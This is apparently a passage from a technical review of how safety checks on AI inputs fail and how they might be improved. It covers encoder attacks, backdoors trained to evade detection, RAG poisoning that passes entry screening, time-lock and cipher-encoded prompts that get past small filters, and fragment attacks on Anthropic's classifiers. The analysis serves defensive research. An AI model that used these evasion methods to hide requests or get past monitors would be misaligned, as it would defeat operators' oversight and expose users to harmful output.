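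A check that trains a small classifier on a public encoder is also at risk, as is the attack detector built by adding learned prompts and an adapter to CLIP. AdvEncoder's pattern would probably disrupt such a check, but it would not necessarily make the check label the input "clean", because AdvEncoder pushes embeddings away from their normal positions without directing them to a particular place.

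This also makes AdvEncoder easier to catch than an illusion. In a plot of the embeddings, the attacked images cluster far from the normal ones, which is what distance checks are designed to detect, though Zhou and colleagues did not test one. An operator who obtained the pattern could also search for it directly, until the attacker made a new one.

A year later, some of the same researchers processed attacked images in 19 ways, including blurring, compression and added noise (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*). AdvEncoder still succeeded more than 40% of the time against each, even at the strongest setting. Removing less important weights from the encoder or training a smaller copy of it did not help much either.

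### An encoder with a hidden rule

No one had tampered with the encoders in these attacks. An attacker who supplies the encoder can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the encoder treat any input with a certain mark as something else. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) planted one in a face encoder. The encoder gave faces with darkened, thickened eyebrows embeddings like those of a target group, and gave other faces nearly normal ones. A customer who trains a classifier on this encoder inherits the backdoor, even if the customer's own data are clean.

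Some checks look for backdoors by adding noise to each image and seeing whether its embedding shifts, as it normally would. In earlier backdoors, the mark dominated the embedding so strongly that noise hardly moved it, which exposed the marked image. Chen and colleagues removed this sign by training their encoder to make the embeddings of marked faces sensitive to noise.

They tested the change with SymND, a noise-based check for face encoders, on a task that classified faces by race. Without the added sensitivity, 99.7% of marked faces were assigned to the attacker's chosen class before SymND filtered the images, and 1.2% afterward. With the added sensitivity, the rate was 99.8% both before and after filtering. Accuracy on unmarked faces was 76.9%, compared with 76.3% for a clean encoder, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

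SymND stopped none of the successful attacks, which is odd. It raises some false alarms, so if marked faces had merely become as stable as ordinary ones, it should have flagged a few of them by chance. They may instead have become less stable than ordinary faces, in which case a check with both an upper and a lower threshold might catch them. Chen and colleagues did not test such a check, and they describe the scores of marked and ordinary faces as overlapping completely.

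Other defences also raised many false alarms. DeDe, which tries to reconstruct each image from its embedding, flagged 4,557 of 4,558 marked faces but also 4,538 of 4,741 clean ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught only 31% of the marked faces. BARBIE inspects the encoder instead of its inputs. It flagged the tampered encoders in every test, but also more than half of the clean ones.

The experiments used small networks and marks added by software, and strong JPEG compression made the backdoor much less effective. Still, a check that uses embeddings from a tampered encoder is unreliable, because the supplier can train the encoder to hide any sign the check is known to use. An independent encoder would not have this backdoor, but its embedding of a marked face might look like that of an ordinary face with dark eyebrows, so the check would not flag it. Comparing the classifications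 based on the two encoders would be more useful, since they should differ for marked faces.

### What a certified encoder guarantees

Because robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, an operator might prefer to make the encoder itself robust. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) does this for encoders that companies offer as an online service. It certifies the label that a customer's classifier gives to a particular image by computing a radius R and guaranteeing that no change to the image smaller than R can alter the label.

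The customer first calculates how far the embedding can move before the label might change. Call this distance R_F. The service then looks for the largest R that satisfies

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2<R}\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2<R_F$$

δ is the change to the image, and its size is measured by the ℓ₂ norm. The exact maximum is too hard to compute for a deep network, so the service calculates an upper bound and searches for the largest R that keeps this bound below R_F. The guarantee therefore holds, but R may be smaller than it needs to be.

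A special training method makes the radius larger. Each layer j of the encoder can stretch distances by at most some factor sⱼ, so

$$\|E(x+\delta)-E(x)\|_2\le s_1s_2\cdots s_n\,\|\delta\|_2$$

If three layers have factors of 2, 1.5 and 1, the embedding can move at most three times as far as the image. With an R_F of 0.6, no change to the image smaller than 0.2 can alter the label. Qu and colleagues add the product of the factors to the training objective, so training tends to keep the product small.

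On photographs of house numbers, this raised the average certified radius from 0.011 to 0.275. The average was 0.171 on CIFAR-10 and 0.033 on a harder task with 200 classes. These guarantees are small, since a change of 0.275 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 image shifts each value by about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, while many of the attacks on image checks used eight levels.

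Certification also takes time and reduces accuracy. The server took about one second per image, compared with 73 seconds for an older method that classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each image. Stronger training for robustness lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

REaaS protects a classifier. The same property would make the encoder a poor detector of small perturbations, like any encoder that ignores fine detail.

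A check that compares images with captions would benefit from a guaranteed limit on how far an attack can move an image's embedding. For embeddings of length 1, moving the image's embedding by a distance m changes its similarity to any text by at most m. In ImageBind, an attack that stopped as soon as the false label became the best match raised the similarity by about 0.17 on average, from 0.09 to 0.26. A guaranteed limit of 0.1 would rule out a rise of that size. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues knew of no multimodal encoder with such a guarantee.

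### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training teaches an encoder to give attacked images nearly the same embeddings as the originals, but it usually doesn't guarantee robustness. For RoCL, an encoder trained this way, Qu and colleagues could certify an average radius of only 0.014 on images of house numbers. Their method can therefore prove very little about RoCL's robustness, though RoCL may still be hard to attack.

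Adversarial training of the encoder gave limited protection against AdvEncoder. It slightly weakened the perturbation attack, but a larger perturbation overcame this defense, and the training had no effect on the patch attack.

The 2024 follow-up proposed Gen-AF, which retrains the encoder and the customer's classifier together. It first changes the encoder slowly to preserve what the encoder has already learned, then uses clean images to retrain the layers that matter least for robustness. Across ten encoders originally trained on CIFAR-10, the defended models averaged 65% to 87% accuracy under the AdvEncoder attack.

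These figures may not be ordinary accuracies. With one encoder, the defended model scored 94% on attacked pictures of animals, while a model with standard training scored 82% on unaltered ones. Perhaps the first score covers only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The attackers also designed their perturbations for the original public encoder, not the retrained one, so the test measures how well Gen-AF resists transferred attacks. To show more than that, Zhou and colleagues would need to attack the retrained model directly.

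### A backdoor that serves the defender

*Backdoor as Probe* turns the backdoor into a defence. Wang and colleagues edit CLIP so that attacked images trigger a planted response:

1. They run 1,000 ImageNet images and attacked versions of them through CLIP, and average the shift that the attack causes at the input to one middle layer.
2. They keep the part of this shift that lies in directions clean images rarely use. This gives a trigger direction t.
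3. They choose an output direction y that clean images also rarely use, starting from a phrase such as "a white teapot".
4. They change the layer's weights W so that t produces y:

$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^\top}{\|t\|^2}$$

The check measures how strongly the layer's output points along y. In the experiments, t has length 5 and y has length 40, which multiplies the input's component along t by 8. A component of 0.1 adds 0.8 to the score, and one of 0.5 adds 4. The threshold is 1.93, which 5% of the clean calibration images exceed. The system adds a small perturbation to flagged images to try to undo the attack, then classifies them rather than rejecting them.

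The edit adds no information, because anyone who can read the layer's input can measure its component along t directly. Wang and colleagues show that clean and attacked images separate much better along y after the edit than before it. That is a weak comparison, since nothing connected y with attacks before the edit. Measuring the input's component along t would have been a better baseline.

As a complete defence, the system did well against weak attacks. With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, it raised CLIP's average accuracy under attack from 1.0% to 52.3% over 16 datasets, while accuracy on clean images fell from 63.6% to 61.1%. R-TPT, another defence, which combines several views of each image, reached 51.2% under attack but took 176 milliseconds per image, compared with 31 for the system. Against AutoAttack at 4/255, *Backdoor as Probe* had the best accuracy on general objects, at 35.3%,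 but its accuracy on scenes was only 8.2%, compared with 26.4% for R-TPT. With LLaVA, it raised caption scores under attack only from 21 to 25 and from 19 to 24.

An earlier defence of this kind, Trapdoor (2020), planted a separate response for each class and flagged images that triggered one. Carlini's *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) showed that an attacker who knows about the defence could reduce the basic version's true positive rate to 0% and its AUROC to 0.02. Trapdoor's designers then amended the defence.

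Wang and colleagues tested an informed attacker, who tries to cause an error while keeping the planted response below the threshold. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%, while unprotected CLIP scored 0.3% under the same kind of attack. But the attacker took only ten steps, tried three weights for evasion, could change each pixel by at most 1/255, and did not account for the repair step. A stronger attack could push accuracy well below 27.2%.

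## What a check before the model cannot see

Some attacks would get past a check even if its encoder were perfect, because the input contains no evidence of them. In other cases the evidence is there, but finding it takes more computation than the check has available. Both problems arise because the check runs before the protected model, and the clearest results on them concern systems built on language models.

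### Screening documents at entry

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the question, so a language model can answer using documents that were not in its training data. An encoder embeds each document when it is added to the collection. The same encoder later embeds the user's question, and the software fetches the k documents (often ten) whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The language model treats these documents as trustworthy background, so anyone who can add one, for example by editing a public wiki or filing a support ticket, can influence its answers.

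An operator can screen documents at entry, before any search can return them. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, describe a check for documents designed to turn up in searches on many unrelated subjects. The operator keeps a list of M reference questions. For each question qⱼ, the threshold τⱼ is the similarity of the document that currently ranks k-th, so a new document d enters the top k if its similarity is higher. The score is the share of reference questions for which this happens:

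$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sim}(d,q_j)>\tau_j\big]$$

Suppose the tenth-ranked documents for four reference questions have similarities of 0.70, 0.65, 0.72 and 0.60, and a new document has similarities of 0.75, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.66. The new document would enter the top ten for the first and fourth questions, two of four, so its score is 0.5.

The main test used 100,000 documents on finance, medicine and science, with 5,571 reference questions. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold was about four questions. At the main test setting, the check caught every attack the researchers simulated directly as an embedding and an average of 91% of those they turned into text. It flagged only 1.1% of general overview passages and 1.2% of random documents.

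However, it also flagged 862 of the 1,000 documents that naturally turn up in the most searches. The high rate is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected these documents by nearly the same quantity that the score measures. Flagging them is still a serious problem, because users' questions lead to these documents most often. Pathak and Sharma suggest using a document's source to decide such cases.

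### Ten harmless documents

Two months later, Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, studied attackers who want to control the answer to a single question. Each of the attackers' documents is relevant to that question and few others, so it gets a low score and passes the check, but the documents do harm in combination. In a test with the language model Qwen2.5-7B, ten such documents took all ten places in the search results, and the model repeated the attackers' claim for 88% of the targeted questions, compared with 0% without the documents.

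Screening new documents in groups helped only partly. With the best combination of group statistics, attackers still held an average of 4.5 of the ten places, and allowing a false positive rate of up to 10% did not reduce this number.

The researchers then trained a classifier on thousands of groups, using every statistic they could calculate from a group's embeddings and the reference questions. It separated attacks from groups of existing documents perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When the legitimate groups were uploads on equally obscure subjects, its AUROC fell to 0.46, about the same as guessing. At an FPR of 1% on a mixed stream of legitimate uploads, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the obscure uploads. It had learned to recognise subjects that few reference questions cover, and both an attacker and a legitimate user may upload ten documents on such a subject.

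The obscure uploads in this test were partly artificial, though, because the researchers moved the embeddings of real documents on one subject to positions like those of the attacks. The existing documents in the easier comparison already included some on little-covered subjects, and the classifier handled them without difficulty. The 4.2% therefore applies where legitimate uploads land in the same places as attacks, and the paper does not measure how often that happens.

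### The impossibility claim and its assumptions

Pathak and Sharma argue that no other entry-time check could do much better. Let A be the distribution of attack groups and B the distribution of legitimate groups of the same size. A check that uses only the new embeddings and the reference questions amounts to a rule about which groups to flag. The total variation distance TV(A, B) is the largest difference between the probabilities that A and B assign to the same set of groups, so for every such rule

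$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\le \text{TV}(A,B)$$

If the distance is 0.05, a check with an FPR of 1% catches at most 6% of attacks. If the distance is 0, it catches exactly 1%. This bound applies to every possible rule, including cleverer statistics and larger classifiers.

The inequality is a standard result, but it limits a check tightly only if the distance is small. The researchers infer from their classifier's failure that the distance is close to 0. But a classifier can fail to separate two distributions that differ, so its failure does not prove that they are the same. The claim that entry-time checks are a dead end therefore depends on experiments with particular classifiers and artificial uploads.

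The claim also covers only checks that have no record of who supplied a document or what users ask. The paper defines these checks as using only a document's embedding, not its text. The researchers did try a filter for unnatural wording, but it failed because the attack documents were as fluent as ordinary ones. They did not try comparing a document's claims with the rest of the collection, which might well have caught the planted claim in their test, a meaningless code.

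Checking the source of each document avoids the limit, because two groups of documents with identical embeddings can come from different people. This check requires reliable identities, which open wikis and forums usually lack. Rejecting everything from unknown sources would also exclude many honest contributors. In their earlier paper, Pathak and Sharma calculated that this rule would meet an FPR of 1% only if the operator already trusted the sources of 99% of the legitimate documents.

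Another option is to wait until somebody asks a question, then check the search results. Pathak and Sharma built a check that looks for results dominated by recently added documents that almost no other question retrieves. Several different questions tend to retrieve a legitimate new upload, while only one retrieves the attack documents. The check caught all the attacks on 300 questions at a false positive rate of 1%.

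None of those attackers tried to evade the check. The researchers expect the signal to weaken if the targeted question is popular, if the documents are no longer new when someone asks it, or if an attacker submits fake questions. A legitimate document that only one person needs would also look suspicious. Because the check reviews recent searches periodically, some users may receive a false answer before it raises an alarm.

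A system can also compare the final answer with other evidence. Some defences get a separate answer from each retrieved document and combine the answers so that a few bad documents cannot determine the result, but this doesn't help when all the retrieved documents are bad.

### A filter with less computing power than the model

A check on a language model's prompts is usually a much smaller model than the one it protects, because running two large models on every request is expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can make harmful prompts undetectable. Its theorem, unlike Tramèr's about image detectors, does not assume that the attacker makes only small changes to an input.

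The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages to the future. Locking a message is quick, but opening it takes a long calculation that extra processors cannot speed up. The best-known puzzle asks for

$$r^{2^t}\bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

where p and q are secret primes. Without them, the only known method is to square r, divide by n, keep the remainder and repeat this t times. Whoever made the puzzle knows p and q and can use a shortcut, which replaces the exponent by its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 55 = 5 × 11. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and its remainder on division by 4 × 10 = 40 is 24. Both 2¹⁰²⁴ and 2²⁴ leave a remainder of 16 on division by 55. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the shortcut still takes a moment while the repeated squaring can take as long as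 the puzzle's maker likes.

The theorem combines such a puzzle with the randomness in generated text:

1. A program that writes varied, innocent prompts makes random choices as it goes, and these choices depend on a string of random bits.
2. An attacker replaces the random bits with a harmful request locked in a puzzle. To anyone who cannot open the puzzle, the locked request looks like random bits.
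3. The prompt that results is therefore indistinguishable from an innocent one for any filter without enough time to open the puzzle.
4. The protected model has more time. It works out which bits produced the prompt, opens the puzzle and carries out the request.

A filter that blocked these prompts would have to block harmless ones at the same rate. Neither more training data nor a better encoder of the same speed would help.

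The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and so do one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved either assumption, but most cryptographers accept both. A large quantum computer would break the 1996 puzzle, but it may not break newer designs based on lattices.

### What the theorem does not prove

Ball and colleagues construct the language model in the proof by adding instructions for finding and opening puzzles to an ordinary model, and they concede that its behaviour may seem contrived. The theorem shows that no fast filter can work for every possible model. It does not show that any given deployed model is open to attack, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch. The result matters most to someone who has to filter a model without knowing how it works inside.

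The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. If the model runs for t steps, the filter must run for fewer than about t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a trillion steps, the filter would have to take fewer than about a million. The theorem as stated does not cover a filter that is as fast as the model or only ten times faster.

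The theorem does not support the conclusion in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) that the results should hold for any filter-based system. It also does not quite support the claim in the published version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability.

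Two related theorems cover filters with any practical amount of computing power, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key for encrypting requests, which resembles a backdoor. Another theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, where an answer's harm shows only after a calculation that is too long for the filter but that someone in the outside world can complete.

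Some evidence suggests that the difference in computing power matters in practice. Ball and colleagues gave 1,097 known attack prompts to two small filters. Llama Guard let 34% of them through, and ShieldGemma 79%. The researchers then encoded the prompts in five ways, using simple ciphers and other codes that a large model can often decode but a small filter can't. Llama Guard then let through between 66% and 88% of the prompts, depending on the code. ShieldGemma's rate rose to between 87% and 92% for four of the codes and fell slightly, to 78%, for the fifth.

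These prompts are much easier to catch than the ones in the theorem, since an operator could reject all text that looks encoded. A prompt that passes the filter may still fail as an attack, and the paper gives only two examples of success against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a leading commercial model.

### Reading the protected model's own features

If the protected model decodes a hidden request, the decoded meaning probably appears in its internal features. A check can read those features instead of decoding the request itself. This check is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on features the model already computes. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the features, as Gorbett and Blanchard's check did for image classifiers, and converts it to a probability of harm at each token (a word or part of a word). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate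 that a probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The filtering theorem does not apply to probes, because it assumes a filter without access to the model's internals. Probes can still fail, since somebody could train a model so that probes don't detect what it has decoded. A probe also works only after the model has processed the input, so it can stop an answer but cannot keep a bad input away from the model.

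Anthropic, where Cunningham and colleagues work, first used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), these added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and caused it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Testers later evaded them by splitting a request into fragments that looked harmless separately, or by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic then built a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt, and later added a probe.

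The table compares four versions of the system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | User traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
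| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 28% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the last version, the probe monitored all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 and passed about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores and recorded its decisions without blocking anyone. It would have refused 0.05% of exchanges, which means at most about 500 false alarms per million, an excellent rate by the standards of the image checks.

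The gain in efficiency is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate for any system in the table. The systems also protected different models, and the rewards for testers changed over time. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the last version.

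Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe complements a separate classifier. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier also worked better than combining the two external ones. However, a single change to the input could fool both the probe and the model it reads, as with a shared encoder.

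Google DeepMind has also deployed probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared them with language models instructed to judge the same prompts, using a weighted error that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% that were uncertain gave a lower error than either did alone, though the uncertainty in these figures is large.

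The simpler probes worked poorly on very long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in prompts that were mostly harmless code. Suppose ten consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1. The average is −0.94, so the prompt looks safe. The selected probe instead averages over short stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which is 5 in this example. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts. Taking a maximum gives a long harmless prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. Two other designs flagged 44% and 82% of such prompts, while the selected probe flagged 1.2%.

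Attackers can still disguise their requests. When another language model rewrote attack prompts to hide their purpose, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. The probe also flagged 6.7% of harmless computer security questions, about ten times its rate on ordinary coding prompts.

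Only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. A company that rents a closed model through an online service, or a regulator testing one from outside, has to rely on inputs and outputs. Ball and colleagues therefore argue that government auditors should have access to a model's weights.
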